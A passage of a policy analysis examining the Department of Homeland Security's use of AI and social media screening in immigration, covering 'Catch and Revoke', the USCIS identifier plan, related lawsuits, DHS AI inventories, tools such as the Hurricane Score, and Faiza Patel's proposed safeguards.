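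A current language model would probably understand both that sentence and the party slang. In their 2025 comments, the Brennan Center and the Knight Institute argue that automated tools still make glaring mistakes. In one of their examples, from 2023, Instagram's translation feature added "Palestinian terrorist" to the profiles of some users who had written an Arabic phrase of gratitude beside a Palestinian flag. An error like this could lead to a visa denial, but this one is three years old. Another example is a tool that labeled parts of the US Constitution as AI-generated, but detecting AI-written text has little to do with reading a post for threats. Neither example gives an error rate for a current model deciding whether someone supports terrorism. DHS would need that rate, broken down by language and dialect, before it could rely on such a model.

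Several of Patel's objections would still apply if a model read every post correctly. A post alone does not show whether someone else was using the account, and a correct reading would not settle what "anti-American" means if officials had not defined the term. It also would not help people whom officers penalize for what others write. In 2019, DHS officers turned away a student of Palestinian descent who was on his way to Harvard. By his account, they objected to political posts that his friends had written and he had not engaged with, and they seem to have understood those posts well enough.

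### "Catch and Revoke"

In March 2025 the State Department launched an AI-assisted program called "Catch and Revoke". It searches social media for foreigners "who appear to support Hamas or other designated terror groups" so the department can cancel their visas. DHS does not run the program, but ICE can arrest people who lose their visas.

Patel argued in her Just Security article that looking for unknown speakers is much harder than vetting a known applicant. An officer vetting an applicant has a name, a date of birth and perhaps a list of accounts, while software searching for unknown speakers has to pick out the relevant posts from everything that people have posted. Officials then have to work out who wrote each post and whether that person holds a US visa. Errors can occur at every step, and the base-rate problem also applies if very few of the people posting about Gaza are visa holders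 who support Hamas.

Patel thought the State Department would probably search for particular words, and she pointed to mistakes from the administration's campaign against diversity programs. Officials put on leave a federal employee whose job involved businesses held by private equity. The Internal Revenue Service cut a passage from its manual about the "inequity" of keeping taxpayers' money too long. The Defense Department marked for deletion mentions of the Enola Gay, the plane that bombed Hiroshima. A language model would avoid most such mistakes, so these examples are evidence against the program only if Patel was right about its method.

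Patel's objection to the terms used to describe the targets is stronger. Trump and members of his cabinet spoke of "pro-Hamas" foreigners, "terrorist sympathizers" and people who were "anti-Semitic". Patel noted that people often use such labels for anyone who criticizes Israel. If officials do the same, a more accurate model will find more critics of Israel.

On March 8, 2025, ICE agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a leader of the pro-Palestinian protests at Columbia University. DHS said he had led activities "aligned" with Hamas, a term Patel could not tie to any law or regulation. The agents told him the government had revoked his student visa and, when they learned he was a permanent resident, said it had revoked his green card too. The only justification in his immigration court papers was a finding by the secretary of state that his presence would harm US foreign policy. Khalil was already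 well known, and Patel does not claim that AI identified him. Trump had promised more arrests, and she expected "Catch and Revoke" to identify some of those people.

DHS also has its own task force that looks for antisemitism on foreign students' accounts. The task force uses tools run by two centers that CBP manages, according to the Brennan Center's *The Government’s Growing Trove of Social Media Data* (2025), by Levinson-Waldman and Naz Balkam.

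The government describes its standards more narrowly than Patel does. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026) quotes a State Department cable of March 25, 2025. The cable says an applicant's posts may prompt further questions, but consular officers can revoke a visa only if specific information makes the holder ineligible under particular provisions of immigration law. Those limits would protect visa holders from officers acting on a vague suspicion, but they would not have helped Khalil, whose case rested on the secretary of state's own finding. In September 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts found that the secretaries of state and homeland security had acted together to target pro-Palestinian noncitizens for deportation, primarily for speech that the First Amendment protects.

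### The USCIS plan to collect identifiers

In 2025 USCIS revived the plan that the White House had rejected four years earlier. Applicants for green cards, citizenship, work permits and other benefits would have to list every social media identifier from the past five years, including those on messaging services such as WhatsApp. Some would also have to list the accounts of their spouses, parents and young children, many of whom are US citizens. The White House approved the plan for one year in February 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Will Collect Social Media Handles from Legal Immigrants* (2026).

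Patel wrote in March 2025 that 33 million additional people would be affected, but USCIS estimated 3,468,668 a year in its September 2025 notice. Patel does not explain her figure, which probably comes from the first Trump administration's plan. That plan also covered CBP's travel forms, and CBP's visa waiver program alone had about 23.6 million travelers a year. The USCIS estimate is the right one for the plan approved in 2026, and all but about 200,000 of the applicants it counts already live in the United States.

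USCIS says it needs the identifiers to verify identities and to screen for threats to national security and public safety. It also cites Trump's January 2025 executive order, which directed agencies to protect Americans from foreigners who plan attacks or "espouse hateful ideology". Part of this is reasonable. When applicants name their own accounts, officers can avoid the unreliable matching that hampered the pilots. Posts might also help with ordinary questions, such as whether a married couple live together, and officers can check what the posts suggest against other evidence.

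But an applicant with something to hide can leave an account off the form, and the 2021 review found little value in identifiers that visa applicants had supplied in the same way. In October 2025 comments, the Brennan Center and the Knight Institute complained that DHS had justified the new plan in even less detail than the rejected one. The comments are from the two organizations, not Patel, and list Levinson-Waldman as director of the Liberty and National Security Program.

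In August 2025 USCIS told officers to treat support for anti-American or antisemitic ideologies as "an overwhelmingly negative factor" in discretionary decisions. The earlier evaluations provide little evidence about this use because they mostly tested whether posts revealed threats. People's posts are a much better guide to their opinions than to plans for an attack. Screening could therefore identify these ideologies fairly well, and Patel's constitutional objection would then matter more than her complaint that screening is ineffective.

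USCIS will also collect identifiers for far more social media accounts than its staff have been reading. It completed 12,502 individual social media checks in fiscal year 2025, about one for every 280 people the plan covers each year. Unless it hires many more reviewers, it will have to leave most of the accounts unread or have software read them. DHS expects most applicants to spend about 40 minutes on the question, which would total about 2.3 million hours a year. The identifiers go into immigration files that DHS keeps until 100 years after a person's birth, even if the person becomes a citizen.

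The State Department now tells students, H-1B workers and many other visa applicants to make their social media profiles public, besides asking for their usernames. On October 1, 2026, it extended this rule to foreign journalists and some Canadian and Mexican professionals, according to IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026).

### Self-censorship and the lawsuits

Patel argues that monitoring also harms people it never flags, because they stop saying what they think. She and her co-authors cite a 2018 study by Elizabeth Stoycheff and others, which found that fear of government surveillance had a substantial chilling effect on internet use among US Muslims and in broader American samples. In an earlier study of Facebook users and National Security Agency surveillance, Stoycheff found that even people who said they had nothing to hide were likely to censor themselves. Both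 studies concern internet surveillance in general and did not measure the effect on immigrants with pending applications, which may well be larger because these immigrants have more to lose than most participants.

Courts have so far given opponents of screening mixed results. In 2019 the Brennan Center and the Knight Institute sued on behalf of two documentary film organizations over the State Department's requirement that visa applicants disclose their social media identifiers, which applies to about 14.7 million applicants a year. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Doc Society v. Pompeo*, in 2023, writing that the claims ran "headlong into the discretion entrusted to Congress and to the President" over immigration. A Knight Institute lawyer called the decision disappointing and said they were considering an appeal.

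Three unions, representing auto workers, communications workers and teachers, filed a broader suit against the State Department, DHS, USCIS and ICE in the fall of 2025. They say the government monitors noncitizens who live lawfully in the United States and punishes them for their views. To show that members were speaking out less, the unions surveyed them and described the experiences of several without naming them. This evidence is more direct than Stoycheff's studies because it comes from people subject to the monitoring. However, members were reporting their own behavior to organizations that oppose the program, and the survey cannot show how much they would have posted without the monitoring.

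In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the unions had no standing to sue because the surveys' combined results and anonymous descriptions did not identify even one member who faced an imminent, credible threat. It also argued that immigration law requires people to challenge deportations in immigration court first. The motion dealt only with whether the court could hear the case, so the government did not have to defend screening people for their opinions.

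Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the motion on October 1, 2026, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026) called the ruling the unions' first major victory in the case. The unions still have to prove that the program exists as they describe it and that it violates the First Amendment.

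## What DHS AI inventories disclose and the safeguards Patel proposes

Researchers had to rely on contracts and privacy notices to learn how ATS and ICE's monitoring tools work. Since 2022 they have also had DHS's AI use case inventory, a public list of the ways the department uses artificial intelligence. President Trump ordered most federal agencies to publish such lists in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into the Advancing American AI Act two years later.

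The first inventories were of little use. In 2022 DHS gave only a summary and a stage of development for each entry, according to the think tank New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. GAO also checked two cybersecurity entries in the DHS inventory and found that one was not AI.

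In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memo requiring safeguards for the listed AI tools, with far stricter rules for those classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The memo defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, and defined safety-impacting AI in a similar way. It presumed that many uses in law enforcement, immigration and travel fell into these categories, but an agency's chief AI officer could decide otherwise after a review. Agencies had to test tools in these categories in real conditions, check them for discrimination, monitor them and disclose their main risks. If a tool did not meet these requirements by December 1, 2024, the agency had to stop using it or get an extension.

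Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, and the budget office replaced the memo in April. The new memo merges the two categories into "high-impact AI" but keeps the "principal basis" test and most of the safeguards, with a deadline of April 3, 2026. It no longer explicitly tells agencies to check whether a tool performs worse for some demographic groups, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

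### From 67 uses to 238

DHS listed 67 uses in its 2023 AI inventory. The figures for the next two editions come from Eric Hysen, the department's chief AI officer under Biden; DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025); Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026); and FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Nextgov's breakdown has no count for USCIS.

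| | December 2024 edition | January 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| All entries, including inactive ones | 197 | 238 |
| Active uses | 158 | 205 |
| Rights- or safety-impacting (2024), high-impact (2026) | 39 | 51 |
| Presumed to be in those categories, but exempted by DHS | 27 | 46 |
| CBP entries | 75 | 83 |
| ICE entries | 27 | 51 |
| USCIS entries | 29 | not given |

The jump from 67 to 158 is a poor measure of how fast DHS adopted AI. Hysen (2024) explained in *AI at DHS* that the department added sensitive tools it had previously kept off the list, merged similar entries, and marked those that were only ideas or not AI. The DHS inspector general later found that the department had at first left 66 uses out of its public reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system. The growth at ICE between 2024 and 2026 is more likely to reflect actual adoption. The agency's new entries included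 three Palantir products and Mobile Fortify, a phone app that agents use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints.

The share of active uses in the protected categories stayed at about a quarter, but DHS exempted a larger share of the tools it had to review. In 2024, it exempted 27 tools from the safeguards and classified 39 as rights- or safety-impacting, an exemption rate of about 41 percent. By January 2026, the rate was 47 percent.

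Classification also affects how much the public learns. Each entry had 17 data fields in 2023 and 54 in 2024, but New America found that DHS had left the questions about adverse impact, demographic disparities and appeals unanswered in 90 percent of entries. That leaves about 20 entries with answers, close to the 24 deployed tools that Hysen said complied with the safeguards, so most of the blanks were probably for tools that DHS had not put in a protected category.

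### What counts as "a principal basis"

CBP's autonomous surveillance towers watch the border with cameras and other sensors. Their software distinguishes people from animals, vehicles and other objects and alerts agents, who look at the image and decide whether to respond. Under the 2024 memo, this kind of location monitoring was presumed to be rights-impacting. Hysen exempted the towers because an agent reviews every alert, but wrote that his decision would change if the software predicted who was a smuggler or dispatched agents by itself. He told CBP to meet the safeguards anyway because of public interest in the towers.

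*A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, a January 2025 Just Security article that New America attributes to the Brennan Center, objects that a factor need only be important to a decision to count as "a principal basis" for it. It argues that the whole purpose of the towers is to start a process that ends with agents finding and detaining people. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) adds that agents cannot watch the entire border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

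The critics are right that the decision to send agents depends on the software, since often nobody would go without an alert. The decision to arrest someone depends on it much less. Mistakes also do little harm, because an agent who gets an alert about a cow can see that it is a cow. The greater concern is that the towers film people in border towns, and testing the software more thoroughly would do little about that. The Intercept (2025) reported that GAO had examined six privacy policies and found the tower program failing all of them. DHS plans to expand the network from 830 towers to 2,300 by 2034, according to EFF.

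The safeguards proposed in the January 2025 article would apply to nearly every AI tool in immigration operations, including a program that tells work permit applicants when their photo is too poor to print. Hysen exempted that program because it doesn't affect the decision. Reviewing it the same way as a tool that predicts people's behavior would waste scarce staff time. The inspector general found that DHS lacked the resources to monitor its AI properly from 2020 to 2023. A better rule would be based on how much harm a wrong output could do before anyone noticed.

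### The Hurricane Score

ICE's Hurricane Score could do a lot of harm this way. ICE releases some people from detention on condition that they check in through monitoring technology while their cases continue. Starting in February 2019, the agency used the score to estimate how likely each of these people was to abscond.

According to DHS's January 2026 inventory entry for the *Hurricane Score*, ICE built the model itself and trained it on closed cases from the monitoring program. An officer or analyst entered details of a person's case, and the model returned a risk score from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. The inputs included the number of violations, time in the program and whether the person had a travel document. The entry also lists age and sex as demographic variables. Officers considered the score when deciding whether to tighten or loosen someone's monitoring.

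Hysen classified the score as rights-impacting because it was one of many factors in officers' decisions. This classification is hard to reconcile with the exemption for the towers, where an officer also makes the final decision, but it does show that DHS did not automatically exempt tools because of human review.

The 2024 inventory named two risks: the model might give high scores to people who were unlikely to abscond, and its training data might not represent the people it was used on. ICE's only stated remedy was to analyze errors during testing and monitor performance. Hysen's team then found that ICE had not tested the score enough for bias. The team worked with ICE to compare scores with what people did, and concluded that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin.

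This check was useful, and it happened because the tool could have been shut down under the memo. But Hysen published no error rates, and a tool can be similarly accurate for different groups and still treat them unequally. For example, the score could be right about 900 out of 1,000 people from each of two countries, but the 100 mistakes in one group could all be people wrongly marked as likely to abscond, and the 100 in the other all people wrongly marked as unlikely to abscond. Hysen does not say whether the team compared the two kinds of error.

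The January 2025 Just Security article points out that the bias review did not address the other risks in the inventory. Hysen's account does not show how often a high score was wrong, or whether officers made better decisions with the score than without it. The score could also have affected the outcomes used to judge it. If ICE watched someone more closely because of a high score, that person might have complied because of the monitoring, or ICE might have been more likely to record a missed check-in. Even so, ICE knew who had absconded and could have published an error rate.

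People with high scores had little chance to object. Shah took the 2024 entry to mean that DHS would not tell them or their lawyers about the result. According to the 2026 entry, legal or operational limits, or government guidance, ruled out an appeal. ICE had retired the score by July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which reported no official reason.

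ICE's Risk Classification Assessment recommends whether to detain someone after an immigration arrest, but it was never in the inventory. Hysen decided that it only automates rules written by people and so does not count as AI. That distinction would matter little to an immigrant facing detention. Patel's objections to ATS concern rules as well as machine learning, so an inventory limited to AI can leave out some of the systems that worry her most.

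### Babel, Fivecast ONYX and CBP's standard answer

CBP used two commercial tools, Babel and Fivecast ONYX, to search social media and other online sources. According to the January 2025 article, which draws on the inventory, Babel helped identify travelers for extra screening. Fivecast also analyzed links between users and produced risk assessments. Hysen wrote that officers used both tools only to investigate people they had already identified by other means. If so, false matches would affect fewer people than in a search of all travelers, but they could still make an innocent person look more suspicious.

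Neither tool met the December 2024 deadline. The budget office gave them and three other DHS tools extensions of up to a year. DHS was to use that time to get information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. CBP was using software on travelers before DHS had all the evidence of accuracy that the rules required. This is some of the inventories' best support for Patel's claim that DHS deploys tools before looking for proof that they work. DHS did plan to drop Fivecast in 2025, but the reason was budgetary.

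A newer CBP entry, DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, describes a high-impact tool that searches large amounts of online data for threats and grounds for refusing entry. According to the entry, an officer checks the results, and CBP does not use them as the sole basis for a decision.

In 2024, CBP gave the same statement for each of its other deployed rights- and safety-impacting tools, saying that tests had found risks, that CBP had dealt with them, and that the details "may be law enforcement sensitive". These tools made up a third of the department's deployed tools in the two categories. They included CBP One, an app for asylum seekers. The app's problems with darker skin and languages were already public. DHS had also described its AI in detail in a privacy assessment months earlier, so CBP could have said more. USCIS named specific risks for a fraud-detection tool called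 ARGOS, such as failing to recognize sarcasm, but described its remedies in jargon that an outsider could not check.

### Does human review catch the mistakes?

DHS's main defense is that officers make the decisions. It justifies most of the exemptions in the January 2026 inventory by claiming that the tool only supports those officers. One example is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from warrants and other records so that ICE officers can find people. DHS says that ELITE produces only address data and that officers check the leads.

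Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, replies that by the time an officer sees the result, software has already chosen what to show and what to leave out. Froude adds that officers cannot forget what they have read, and cites a meta-analysis of fake news and false memories, but reading fake news is quite different from checking an address or an alert. New America and the January 2025 article cite broader research that people tend to defer to automated advice. None of this research measures how often DHS officers do so.

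In *AI Insight Forum* (2023), a statement to senators, Patel offers more concrete evidence from the FBI. In 2016 GAO found that the bureau had not tested how often its facial recognition system produced false matches. The FBI reasoned that the system only generated leads for agents to review, so it had no false positives to count. Patel also points to several wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, after police facial recognition matched the wrong person. These cases show that human review can fail, but not how often it does. The FBI example also shows that an agency can use the promise of human review as a reason not to measure its software's mistakes.

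DHS could publish how often officers overrule a tool and how often they are right to do so, which would help settle whether they defer to it blindly. Officers should rarely overrule a tool that is usually correct, so a low overrule rate would not prove blind deference. DHS would also need to know whether officers catch the tool's errors.

### Criticism of the newest inventory

In July 2026, DHS updated the January 2026 edition of its inventory, three months after the deadline for proving that high-impact tools met the safeguards. The update filled in most of the missing safeguard information, but some changes made the record worse. CBP downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted the tool's safeguard answers. ICE moved a license plate tool back to the pilot stage, where many of the rules do not apply, although the tool had been in operation since September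 2025.

Other changes were in line with what critics wanted. TSA reclassified a screening tool as high-impact. ICE disclosed the vendor, risks and safeguards of a high-impact translation tool, apparently the same one that DHS had earlier said did not affect rights. But the tool had been in use for a year before the inventory listed it as in use.

In September, Froude accused DHS of declining to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact. The accusation is too broad, because Mobile Fortify was on the high-impact list and so was the Hurricane Score until ICE retired it. Froude's criticism fits ELITE and the towers better.

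The following month, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in the Just Security article *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Patel was not a co-author. GAO had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. Both can be right, because an entry can have every field filled in and still give the public very little information, and because DHS deleted some answers after GAO's review.

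In January, for example, ICE was using Mobile Fortify without a finished impact assessment or an appeal process. According to the updated entry, ICE has "sufficient monitoring protocols" but does not test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. The entry gives no results or error rate.

DHS did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment in January or July. Its public defense is the reasoning in the inventory and the benefits listed there, such as faster identification and less time spent searching records by hand.

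### What became of Patel's proposals

Patel's 2023 statement asked Congress to extend AI safeguards to national security agencies. In a May 2024 Just Security article, *As DHS Implements New AI Technologies, It Must Overcome Old Shortcomings*, Patel and Spencer Reynolds, a Brennan Center colleague, set out what DHS could do on its own.

Patel wanted DHS to keep AI out of programs that had not been shown to work, especially social media monitoring and traveler vetting. DHS has done the opposite with the CBP social media tool and the new USCIS Vetting Center. A strict version of the proposal would also prevent useful trials. If a program fails because officers cannot read enough posts, better software might fix it, but nobody could find out without testing it. A small trial with a control group and no consequences for applicants would avoid most of the harm Patel fears.

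Their call for testing and independent evaluation had more success. The 2024 memo required both for rights-impacting AI, and the 2025 memo still requires testing before deployment. But DHS can meet the independence requirement with its own staff. The independent reviewer for the Hurricane Score, for example, was the department's chief AI officer, who was outside ICE but answered to the same secretary.

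Patel and Reynolds also wanted waivers to be rare, temporary and unavailable for new technology. Hysen issued none in 2024, but DHS had less need of them because it could also exempt a tool by reclassifying it, which the article had warned about too. The 2025 memo still allows both waivers and reclassification.

One of the five tools that got an extension was CBP's translation app, which officers use for informal conversations. Shutting it down on the deadline could have left travelers and officers unable to understand each other. An extension makes sense for a tool like this if the agency gives a reason and sets an end date. The case for extending Babel is weaker because a wrong result can harm a traveler who never learns the software was involved.

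There is no record of DHS adopting the proposal for a separate chief AI officer. Hysen was also the chief information officer, and Patel and Reynolds feared that his responsibility for getting technology into use would crowd out the work of protecting people from it. He still held both posts at the end of the Biden administration, and neither FedScoop nor Nextgov mentioned a later separation of the posts when covering the 2026 inventory. The article also called the office underfunded. DHS had asked for $5 million to staff it in 2025, while another part of the budget proposal listed $9.9 million for two full-time employees.

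The inventory still excludes national security systems. Biden put them under a separate memorandum in October 2024, despite Patel's request for common rules. The exclusion covers the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which compiled dossiers on racial justice protesters in 2020 and used a tool called Tangles to infer people's sentiments and map their connections. Patel and Reynolds had asked the secretary to voluntarily apply the ordinary safeguards to this office and to any system used for both intelligence and law enforcement.

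Some secrecy is legitimate. A smuggler who knew which travel patterns triggered an inspection could avoid them, and a detailed account of a tool's weaknesses could help people evade it. Knowing only that a tool exists, what it is for and how often it makes mistakes would help them much less. In 2024 DHS listed every tool covered by the ordinary rules, even when it withheld some details. The Justice Department said it had favored partial release over complete withholding in its own inventory (DOJ, 2025). Both examples support Patel's argument that agencies can disclose systems without giving away their methods.

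Redress has improved mainly in written policy. Patel asked Congress to make DHS and the FBI review their complaint procedures and account for AI in them. The 2025 memo requires an appeal process for high-impact tools, but the Hurricane Score had none, and TSA marked the requirement "not applicable" for its newly upgraded screening tool. FedScoop quoted a policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology warning that the TSA tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from traveling.

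DHS has also weakened the offices that could have helped. In 2024, its civil rights office reviewed how AI tools were classified before Hysen made the final decisions. New America reported that the 2025 cuts hit that office and the ombudsmen for immigration benefits and detention. In 2023, Patel proposed an outside watchdog, either a stronger PCLOB or a new body for AI, but PCLOB has lost most of its members.
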